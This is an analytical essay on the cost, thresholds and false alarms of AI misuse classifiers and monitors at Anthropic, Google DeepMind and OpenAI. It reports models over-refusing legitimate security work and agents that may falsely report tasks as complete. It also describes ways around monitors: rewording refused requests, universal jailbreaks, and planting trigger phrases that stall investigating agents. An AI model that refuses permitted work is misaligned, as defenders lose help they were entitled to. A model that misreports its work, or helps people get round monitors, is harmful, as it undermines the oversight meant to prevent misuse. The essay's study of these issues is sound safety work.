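z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a 16-token window scores +8 and the other 15 each score −1, the average is about −0.4, so a probe that flags averages above zero would not flag the text. If all 16 tokens score +2, the average is +2 and the probe flags it. Of the window lengths the team tried, about 16 tokens worked best.

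In live use, the system replaces this with a running average:

new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old average

The fixed number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest token. The system needs to store only one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 scores.

The probe also needed a different way of penalising errors during training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe makes a prediction at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless, even though that score is correct at that point.

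Anthropic's solution was to give more weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest. The penalty at a position, ℓₜ, is −ln pₜ if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless, where pₜ now comes from the smoothed score. The total penalty, or loss, is a weighted sum:

loss = a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + …

aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

The number τ controls how strongly the loss favours high scores, and the team set it to 1. Suppose that an exchange has only three positions, with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and +3. The third position then gets 99.5% of the weight. The loss depends on the true label:

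| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to flag the third position, and the weighted loss hardly penalises the low scores before it. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the third position is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is about three times as large as with equal weights. This weighting suits a streaming check because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the smoothing and the weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

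In the final system, the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalates go to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on a combination of the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works well because the probe's scores differ more from a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores differ from each other. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula puts the compute required at about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. That agrees with the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports over the earlier cascade.

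### What the cost and refusal figures mean

Anthropic compared its four designs on computing cost and on refusals in live traffic:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

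The 100 in the first row represents the computing used by the older safeguard, excluding the model it protects. If that safeguard adds 23.7% to the model's computing, one that uses 3.5% as much adds about 0.8%. The conversion is rough because the models and classifiers had changed since the 23.7% estimate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives a similar figure for the added computing, roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

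The 87% drop in refusals reported in the same summary, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The traffic and the model also changed between them. The 0.38% is the difference in refusal rate between a protected and an unprotected model on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted in 2025 that this difference was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the new system flagged in its shadow run.

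The table offers a closer comparison, because its first row is Anthropic's own later version of the two-classifier design. The rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though the comparison is imperfect because the designs ran at different times. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, so its main advantages were that it needed less computing and better resisted red-teamers.

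### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI divide the work

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini uses two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. At Anthropic, by contrast, the probe never blocks an exchange without the second classifier. Google DeepMind's design saves computing on obvious attacks, but it flags a harmless request with a very high score without a second check.

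When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors, weighted by type, than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so this is weak evidence that the cascade is more accurate. The evidence that it is cheaper than Flash alone is much stronger, because the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

As the second stage, Flash gave better results than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers did not count the cost of the reasoning Pro did before answering. The study covered only checks on requests, not on answers.

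OpenAI has used far more computing for some of its checks. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model. When it launches a new product, it often starts with strict rules and a lot of checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing.

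Anthropic's 2025 system added 23.7% to the model's own computing, which is about 19% of the total. OpenAI's highest figure is slightly below that share and far above the 1% of Anthropic's newer system. Being above the newer system doesn't show that OpenAI's is less efficient, because OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner for images and video as well as text, and for subjects such as self-harm, while Anthropic's classifiers cover only weapons.

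OpenAI also uses cascades. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out content on the subject and Safety Reasoner reviews it. This first stage looks for a topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for harm, so a biology student's homework is more likely to get a second check at OpenAI. When the review would take too long, OpenAI sometimes runs it in the background and can step in later. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than a slower model that reasons from a policy.

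### A tenth of a second for a card payment

Payment companies have worked under strict time limits for years. *How we built it*, by an engineer on Stripe's fraud team, describes Radar, a system that scores each card payment between the customer's click and the confirmation. Radar uses more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment to decide in less than 100 milliseconds whether to let it through, block it or send it for additional security checks, so only the risky payments face a longer process.

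Despite this limit, Stripe moved from logistic regression, a simple model that uses the same kind of weighted sum as Anthropic's probe, to large neural networks. Until mid-2022, Radar combined a neural network with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Simply removing XGBoost would have lowered recall by 1.5%, so the team redesigned the network to make up for the loss.

Stripe's stated reason for this change is training time, not the time needed to score a payment. Without XGBoost, training took less than two hours, a reduction of more than 85%, and engineers could run several experiments in a day. Stripe's account also says that the network's size was limited by the risk that a deeper network would memorise random noise. The 100-millisecond limit probably ruled out some options, and Stripe's job notice *Machine Learning Engineer, Radar* lists delay and running cost among the things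 engineers must weigh against model quality. But neither source identifies a model that Stripe rejected for being too slow.

An AI developer would find the same limit harder to meet. Radar makes one decision per payment from a fixed set of characteristics, while the average input in Anthropic's sample was more than 19,000 tokens long and the answer needed checking as well. The delays also add up for agents, since 50 calls with a 100-millisecond check before each take an extra five seconds.

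## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

The company has to set a threshold for each check, however it arranges them. At its current setting, the prototype catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. To decide whether to change that setting, the company needs to know how many people each alternative would interrupt and how bad an interruption is compared with a miss.

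### Precision when harm is rare

Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The company handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, so b is 0.00001. In the table, recall stays at 95% and only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Harmful exchanges flagged per day | Precision |
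|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the service interrupts about 1,050 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it catches, compared with about 53 at 0.05%. If each flagged exchange took three minutes to review, the 1% rate would require about 626 reviewers working eight hours a day, and the 0.05% rate about 32.

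The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses the example of a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. A detector that caught both break-ins and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise one false alarm a day, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

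Detecting more break-ins hardly improves precision. At the lower false-alarm rate, raising the share detected from 70% to 100% increases precision only from 58% to 66%. Axelsson compared published test results with the required false-alarm rate and found that several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

Axelsson worried about how false alarms affect the person reading them. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he used studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

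A safeguard that blocks automatically can be useful at a precision so low that a human reviewer would give up, but harmless users then have their exchanges blocked. Low precision also limits what the company can reasonably do after one flag. At 1.9%, closing the account behind every flagged exchange would mean acting on about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, which is a reason to consider milder responses.

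*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. The company might, for example, wait for a second flag before it reviews an account. If a harmless user sends 20 exchanges a day and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, about one user in 100 gets at least one flag that day, but only about one in 21,000 gets at least two. In practice, flags on the same user are rarely independent. Waiting is also a poor policy when a single answer could do serious damage.

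### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

One way to choose a threshold is to put a cost on each kind of mistake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

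expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of letting it pass = p × C_FN

Flagging is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag any exchange with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

The same rule works in the opposite direction for spam filters. A missed spam message is only a nuisance, but a real message that the filter deletes may be a job offer or a hospital appointment, and the recipient may never know about it. Someone who considers losing one real message as bad as receiving 999 missed spam messages should have the filter delete only mail that is at least 99.9% likely to be spam. Moving suspected spam to a folder where the recipient can find it makes a mistake less harmful. If misfiling a real message is only nine times as bad as missing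 a spam message, the threshold falls to 90%.

For card payments, the costs of mistakes vary with the purchase. Suppose that wrongly declining a $100 purchase costs a shop $15 in lost profit and goodwill, while accepting a fraudulent one costs the full $100. The shop should decline when the chance of fraud exceeds 15/115, or about 13%. For a $1,000 purchase, where wrongly declining might cost $60, the threshold is about 6%.

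The cost of wrongly declined payments is hard to measure. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on card fraud, describes a decision to accept or reject a payment before anyone knows whether it is fraudulent. If the company accepts the payment, it can find out later. If it declines the payment, there is no completed transaction for the cardholder to dispute, so the company may be unable to tell whether it stopped a fraud or refused a legitimate customer. A payment company can get some evidence by accepting a small random share of the payments it would normally decline, though this lets some fraud through. An AI developer could do the same with minor misuse, but not with requests for help with weapons.

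The rule also requires a true probability, which a classifier's score may not be. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives an exchange a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. On the company's traffic, harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 99,999 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 99,999, or about 1 in 11,000. If the company compared the uncorrected 90% with a 1% threshold, it would flag an exchange that it should let pass. Elkan also proves a theorem on how to change the proportion of negative examples in the training set to get the right decisions for given costs.

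### When a miss could be catastrophic

The expected-cost rule gives strange results when a miss could lead to a disaster. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 and a biological attack would cost $10 billion. Under the rule, a company should flag any exchange with more than a one-in-10-billion chance of being harmful. The average exchange on its service has a one-in-100,000 chance, which is 100,000 times the threshold. The company would have to block nearly everything, including most requests for recipes, because no classifier can be that certain that a request is harmless.

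The best reply is that $10 billion is the cost of an attack, not of a missed exchange. Most people who ask a harmful question never carry out an attack, and those who try may fail or may have found the answer elsewhere. If one missed exchange in a million leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the expected cost of a miss is $10,000. The threshold is then about one in 10,000, and the average exchange falls well below it.

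The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. If the true figure is one in 10,000, a miss costs $1 million, the blocking threshold falls to one in a million, and the company would again block the average exchange. Nobody can estimate the chance well enough to rule out either figure.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on how many requests the company refuses. Refusing one recipe request may cost $1, but refusing nearly every request destroys the service and sends its users to other models, some with no safeguards. The rule treats each exchange separately, so it leaves out this effect unless the company raises C_FP as refusals increase.

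A developer who believes the catastrophic figure also has better options than setting a very low threshold on all traffic. It can withhold the dangerous ability, limit who has access to it, or be strict only on a narrow subject. Anthropic, for instance, blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it knows are probably harmless. These replies show that the rule need not lead to absurd results, but they don't supply a number for the threshold.

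### Fixing a budget for false alarms

The company can set a threshold without estimating how bad a catastrophe would be. It decides how many harmless exchanges it is willing to interrupt, then catches as much harm as it can within that limit. Suppose it sets the limit at 0.05%, or about 5,000 exchanges a day. It scores a random sample of 100,000 exchanges from its own traffic, of which only about one should be harmful, and puts the threshold just below the 50th-highest score. It repeats this for each candidate classifier and keeps the one with the highest recall on known attacks.

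The sample has to be large because the threshold depends on only its top 50 scores. Even with 50 scores, chance alone could make the true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.036% to 0.064%, or 3,600 to 6,400 false alarms a day. With a sample of 10,000, only five scores would determine the threshold.

A false-alarm budget implies a limit on how many false alarms the company will accept to prevent one miss, even if nobody writes that limit down. Suppose the prototype has 95% recall when it flags 1% of harmless exchanges, but only 80% when the company raises the threshold to meet the 0.05% budget. Meeting the budget avoids about 95,000 false alarms a day but misses 15 more harmful exchanges. By choosing this budget, the company has decided that preventing one miss isn't worth about 6,300 false alarms. It would be wise to do this calculation before agreeing to the budget, since 0.05% can sound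 as reasonable for nerve agents as for essay cheating, even though a miss is far more serious for nerve agents.

This comparison uses the additional flags rather than average precision because the company can choose to avoid them. At the lower threshold, about one in 1,000 of all flags is harmful, but only about one in 6,300 of the additional flags is.

A fixed budget also stays the same when the danger changes, unless somebody revises it. If attacks became ten times as common, the same score would indicate a higher probability of harm, and the expected-cost rule, by contrast, would flag more exchanges.

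Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard limits on the false-positive rate while developing Google's probes, but found the sudden jumps in the results confusing. With a limit of 0.05%, a probe that flagged 0.049% of harmless prompts would qualify and one that flagged 0.051% would not, although the difference would be hard to detect with a small sample.

### How Google DeepMind weighted its errors

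The Google DeepMind team settled on a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The team says it chose these weights because attacks are very rare, the system should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, and occasionally flagging a harmless security question is acceptable.

The data the team used to set thresholds contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The threshold therefore minimised:

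(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

The weight of 2 affected how the team compared finished classifiers, but it had no direct influence on where each threshold went.

The weights count the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. That does not make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss, because the two rates cover very different numbers of exchanges. On the invented company's traffic, one percentage point of false positives is about 100,000 exchanges a day, while ten percentage points of misses is ten exchanges. The weights treat these as equally bad, so one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. Google has not published its base rate, so its own ratio could be quite different.

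The low weight on security questions also has to be converted to a weight per exchange. If such questions made up 1% of the company's harmless traffic, a weight of 2 would be spread over about 100,000 exchanges, and each would count about four times as much as an ordinary exchange. If they made up more than about 4%, each would count less than an ordinary exchange. You cannot tell whether the weights disadvantage security workers without knowing how many security questions a service receives.

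The team had originally given misses a weight of 1, found that the classifiers missed far too many attacks, and raised it to 5. It published both sets of results for the design it selected:

| Error | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security requests flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 1.64% | 11.48% |
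| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

On the company's traffic, the higher weight would catch about eight more harmful exchanges a day, if those exchanges resembled the short attacks, and raise about 49,000 more false alarms. That is about 6,000 false alarms for each additional catch. The change is worth making if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, but not if it is as bad as 2,000, the figure implied by the original weight at this base rate.

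People discussing security would have noticed the change most, because the share of their harmless conversations that the probe flagged rose sevenfold, while the share of ordinary prompts it flagged rose a little over threefold.

### Who receives the false alarms

Suppose the company meets its 0.05% budget, 1% of its users are specialists such as security engineers and virologists, and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of the specialists' exchanges. If everyone uses the service equally, the specialists contribute 0.04 percentage points (1% × 4%) to the 0.05% average, and the other 99% of users contribute the remaining 0.01 points.

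| | Specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 1% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | about 0.01% |
| False alarms per day | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Average wait between false alarms at 25 exchanges a day | 1 day | about 13 months |

Most people almost never see a false alarm, while a security engineer loses a request to one every working day and probably considers the product broken. A manager who sees only the average might wrongly think that each user has a false alarm every couple of months.

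Students defending computer networks had a similar problem with older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was much higher for some of the most urgent work, including malware analysis (34.3%) and system hardening (43.8%), which means closing a system's weak points. The models refused none of the requests for log analysis.

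The model refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Telling the model that the work was authorised also seemed to increase refusals. It refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that did not. The requests with statements could have been riskier to begin with, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and submitted the same requests again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the statements themselves caused some of the refusals. A possible explanation is that attackers often make the same claim to get past safeguards.

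The exact percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The study also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, and it tested the models' own behaviour rather than separate classifiers. The difficulty it describes is likely to outlast these figures, because defenders have to discuss the same techniques as attackers.

A developer can also set a separate limit for each group of users. Kramár and colleagues did something similar in an early experiment that used AlphaEvolve to improve their probes. They set it to minimize the largest weighted error rather than the average. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 40 for false alarms on long prompts, 6.7 for false alarms on security questions and 4 for misses. Under these weights, flagging 0.1% of ordinary prompts is about as bad as flagging 3% of security questions or missing 5% of attacks. A probe that flagged 10% of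 security questions would therefore score badly however well it did on everything else, whereas with an average, good results elsewhere could offset those false alarms. The weights still allowed a false-alarm rate 30 times as high on security questions as on ordinary prompts.

### Repeated checks in an agent's work

False alarms add up over an agent's task just as slow checks do. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag in a 200-call task is:

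1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

False alarms would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless tasks. To bring this down to 1%, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005% per call, ten times lower.

The calculation assumes that each call has the same independent chance of a false flag. The result is quite different with the specialists described above. A specialist's agent, with a 4% chance per call, would almost certainly have a false flag in 200 calls, and would have about eight on average. Anyone else's agent would have about a 2% chance of a false flag in 200 calls. Overall, about 3% of tasks would be interrupted instead of 9.5%, but a third of the interrupted tasks would belong to the specialists, who could hardly use agents at all.

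Repeated checks also give the safeguard more chances to catch an attack. If an attack takes five harmful calls and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of flagging each one, it flags at least one of them 97% of the time. A company could therefore use a higher threshold for each call in an agent's task than it would for a single question. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a classifier that misses the first call of an attack is more likely to miss the next, and the first flag may come after the damage is done.

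A person can often get past a false alarm by rewording the request. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent may instead fail silently and report a task as complete when it has left a system exposed. Each false positive therefore does more harm with an agent than with a person, regardless of how often they occur.

### Security staff blocked during an incident

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to use leading models from commercial providers to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then used GLM-5.2,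 a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers.

*The safety penalty* (2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost, but reports that its AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The case is good evidence that safeguards can block defenders in an emergency, but weak evidence of how much harm the block did. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

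Cisco Talos had measured the problem in its own test that August. *Choose your fighter* (2026) describes giving models about 80,000 simulated log records and asking whether the records were real or artificial. In early trials with Claude Fable, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. Ten of the 20 planned reviews never produced a result, despite retries. The account was enrolled in an Anthropic programme that relaxes safeguards for recognised security professionals.

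These numbers are small and come from one task, so 21 in 31 is not a general refusal rate. The classifier's error rate per call could also be far below two-thirds, because each attempt was an agent's task with many steps. If each attempt had included 200 checked calls and false positives were independent, a false-positive rate of about 0.6% per call would have been enough to stop 21 of the 31 attempts.

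Cisco Talos left Fable out of the main comparison because of the refusals. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed every planned round at all six reasoning settings, so a commercial model could do the task. A developer that counts only the requests it refuses will underestimate the cost of its false alarms, because customers who have given up no longer send requests.

Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates and, if necessary, to send refused requests automatically to a less restricted model that they control. This weakens the first developer's case for a low threshold, because false alarms then move legitimate work to a model with fewer safeguards, and attackers can switch to such a model too. Cisco Talos also argues that models with downloadable weights have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, but it gives no measurements. A block can still prevent more harm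 if the remaining gap is large than if it is small.

In a later Cisco Talos newsletter, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, the same author denies opposing safeguards and wants security teams to control the ones they use. The author warns that refusals can stall an investigation run by agents while a human steps in, giving the attacker time to finish, and that an attacker might cause this on purpose. Someone who knew which phrases trigger a block could leave them in files an investigating agent will read.

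## Choosing what happens when a request is flagged

At a 0.05% false-positive rate, whatever the invented company does to each harmful exchange it catches, it also does to about 53 harmless ones.

The table applies that ratio to the usual responses. The last column is a rough judgement for misuse that is serious but not catastrophic.

| Response | Cost for each harmful exchange caught | What an attacker learns | Precision needed |
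|---|---|---|---|
| Only log the exchange | No interruption, but staff may later read private text | Nothing | Very low |
| Delay the answer for a ten-second check | About nine minutes of waiting in total | Something looked suspicious | Low |
| Use a weaker model | 53 poorer answers | Little, unless the attacker checks which model replied | Low to moderate |
| Refuse | 53 lost answers | Which wording fails | Moderate |
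| Ask for proof of identity | Up to 53 people asked for documents | The account is under suspicion | Moderate |
| Send to human review | More than four hours of staff time | Nothing until the reviewer acts | Moderate |
| Restrict the account | Up to 53 people locked out | The account is no longer useful | High |

A refusal is quick and clear, so an honest user can reword the request or go elsewhere, but an attacker can also keep rewording until one version gets an answer. Vague refusals reveal less to attackers, but they also leave honest users unsure what to change. For requests for help with a weapon, it makes sense to refuse at much lower precision than the table suggests.

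Logging alone, like checking an answer after the user has seen it, suits only misuse that takes many exchanges.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

OpenAI had to choose among these responses in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI was not certain the model was that capable but could not rule it out. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to help fully with low-risk security work and to refuse harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords. For high-risk requests that could have a legitimate purpose, such as those about complex exploitation techniques, the model gives the most helpful answer it can without the risky information.

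A separate monitor checks the prompts, the answers and the agent's commands. Like OpenAI's cascade for biology, it passes anything on the subject to a slower reasoning model, which sorts it by risk. OpenAI tested the slower model on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and its precision was 37.1% on prompts and 24.1% on answers. Ordinary traffic has easier harmless cases but far fewer harmful ones, so precision in live use could be higher or lower. Even so, closing an account after one flag from such a monitor would be hard to justify. OpenAI instead sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

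Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, explains that the whole request went to GPT-5.2, an older model. A developer whose request was flagged by mistake still got an answer, but it could be slower and the code could be worse. Vaughan also warns companies required to keep records of their software development that a session may run on a different model from the one they selected.

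A fallback protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, and the gap here may have been modest. Irregular, a security lab that tested the models, found that a version of GPT-5.2 solved all of the lab's simulated network attacks and 80% of its challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% and 72%. The comparison is imperfect because the lab ran the two models with different supporting software. OpenAI treated the newer model as more dangerous because it was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's own tests.

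### The February 2026 fault

Within a week of the release, users were complaining that OpenAI had switched their model without telling them. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer says Codex suddenly became much slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 had answered a request on 12 February. The rerouting later returned, even though the customer had verified their identity by then.

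A bug had reportedly caused OpenAI's system to flag some users by mistake, and the company appears to have fixed it without those users having to do anything. A company message from this period, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, told people that they could regain access by verifying their identity and that OpenAI planned to add to Codex notices about rerouting. The complaints are good evidence that users found the switch hard to recognise, but they don't show how many people the bug affected. Some may also have come from the monitor's ordinary false alarms.

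The main argument for a hidden switch is that an attacker who doesn't notice it has no reason to try a new approach. But the customer on Hacker News found the switch by reading the model's name in a log, and a competent attacker could do the same. Ordinary users were the most likely to miss it, and they might blame themselves or the product for the worse results. Anthropic has also used fallbacks and hidden restrictions, so it has faced the same problem as OpenAI.

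### Telling the user about an extra check

For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI shows a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. If the check clears the answer, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". Where the option appears, the user can also retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that does not use this extra check. OpenAI says this control will not switch models silently.

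This is a better way to handle an uncertain flag, because most harmless users lose only some time and can decide whether to accept a weaker model. But it has not replaced rerouting everywhere. OpenAI's help page for verified security users still lists messages about requests going to a fallback model.

The delays can also become a serious burden. After an account makes many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the check on every request from that account to certain models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. New risky activity extends the period. If each check took ten seconds, an agent making 50 calls would take more than eight extra minutes. A security engineer whose ordinary work raises a flag every day might never return to normal service.

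### When flags count against an account

OpenAI also keeps a record of flags for each account. Depending on the case, it may warn the user, restrict access to advanced cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban the account. Vaughan's guide describes an intermediate step in which OpenAI reroutes all of an account's requests until the user gets verified access or the restriction ends.

The argument for judging accounts is that a serious computer attack takes many steps, and one request rarely reveals the whole plan. An account's record also gives OpenAI another chance to catch someone who gets past the monitor. Before the release, red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks against the monitor. OpenAI went ahead with the release partly because it had other layers of defence, including continued monitoring of people who jailbreak the model.

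For the invented company, waiting for several flags before acting removes most false alarms for almost everyone except specialists. If each user has 25 exchanges a day, the company has about 400,000 users, including 4,000 specialists who each get about one false alarm a day. If the company restricts any account that gets three flags in a five-day week, and the flags are independent, it will restrict about 3,500 specialists in the first week, but only about one of the other 396,000 users every two months.

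The same rule would almost certainly catch an attacker who sent five harmful requests in a week, but it would miss one who spread them over several accounts.

Even a correct flag can be poor evidence of wrongdoing. OpenAI's monitor flags high-risk activity, and a security engineer testing an employer's network may do much of it legitimately. A measured precision of 37% therefore does not mean that 37% of flagged users are attackers. When deciding what to do with an account, OpenAI also considers signs of the user's intent and the potential for real-world harm, and it sends certain high-risk cases to human reviewers.

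Mistaken flags can affect people whose work has little to do with security. In a forum post titled *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a customer reports getting a warning after using Codex mainly to write and edit web pages. This is only the customer's side, but it shows that someone warned about their account may have little idea what caused it, whereas someone who has a single request refused at least knows which request to look at.

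The response to a flagged request can harm more people when a business builds its own product on a developer's model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for such businesses, explains that too much suspicious traffic can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily. If the business gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may be able to cut off only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, for example, one student at a school of 5,000 could interrupt everyone's work.

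OpenAI may also immediately block individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, presumably because it has less of a record to examine later.

### How much human review costs

Human review seems an obvious answer to low precision, but it takes a lot of time. If the invented company sends 5,000 flags a day to reviewers and each takes five minutes, the work comes to:

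5,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 417 hours a day

That is 52 people working eight hours each, with no time for breaks, training or difficult cases. Because flags arrive every day and people work five days a week, the company would need about 73 reviewers, or twice as many if two people had to agree on every decision. Each reviewer would see about 96 flags a day, fewer than two of them harmful.

A small shortage of reviewers soon causes long delays. If 5,000 flags arrive each day and the team can handle 4,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day and reaches 30,000 after a month. A new flag would then wait more than a week if reviewers took cases in order. OpenAI recognises that false positives in its own system add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

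The company could have another model read the flagged exchanges first. Suppose this model passes on 90% of the harmful exchanges and only 5% of the harmless ones. Of each day's 5,000 flagged exchanges, 95 of them harmful, about 330 would reach a person. Reviewing them would take about 28 hours, and about a quarter would be harmful. However, nine or ten harmful exchanges a day would never reach a reviewer, in addition to the five that the classifier had already missed.

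Reviewing whole accounts would also help, since one reviewer could look at ten related flags together and understand the user's project. But reviewers need to know the subject. Someone with no security training might mistake an ordinary penetration test, which is an authorised attack on a client's system, for a crime. OpenAI notes that even experts may disagree about borderline cases.

In either arrangement, a person is too slow to approve each answer in a live chat. Human review is more useful for deciding whether to restrict an account and for checking a sample of the decisions the software makes alone.

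### Asking who the user is

Payment companies can put a doubtful payment through an extra check, as Stripe's Radar does, instead of declining it. The cardholder's bank might ask for approval in its app. A genuine customer loses perhaps half a minute, while a thief who has only the card number will usually fail.

The check works because the main question is often whether the buyer is the cardholder. It is much less useful when the real cardholder is committing the fraud. AI developers usually face this harder problem because they need to know what a person intends to do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone repairing the software or someone planning to attack it. Checking a passport doesn't show which, but it makes it harder for a banned user to return and gives the company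 someone to hold responsible.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced security abilities by default, but people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep that access. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, each requiring its own approval.

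The best argument for such a programme is that it allows different thresholds for different people. Specialists receive 4,000 of the invented company's 5,000 daily false alarms. If three-quarters of them verified their identity and the company relaxed the classifier for them enough to cut their false alarms by 90%, the daily total would fall by 2,700, with no change to the threshold for anyone else. Without verification, the company would have to either make attacks easier for everybody or leave many specialists unable to work.

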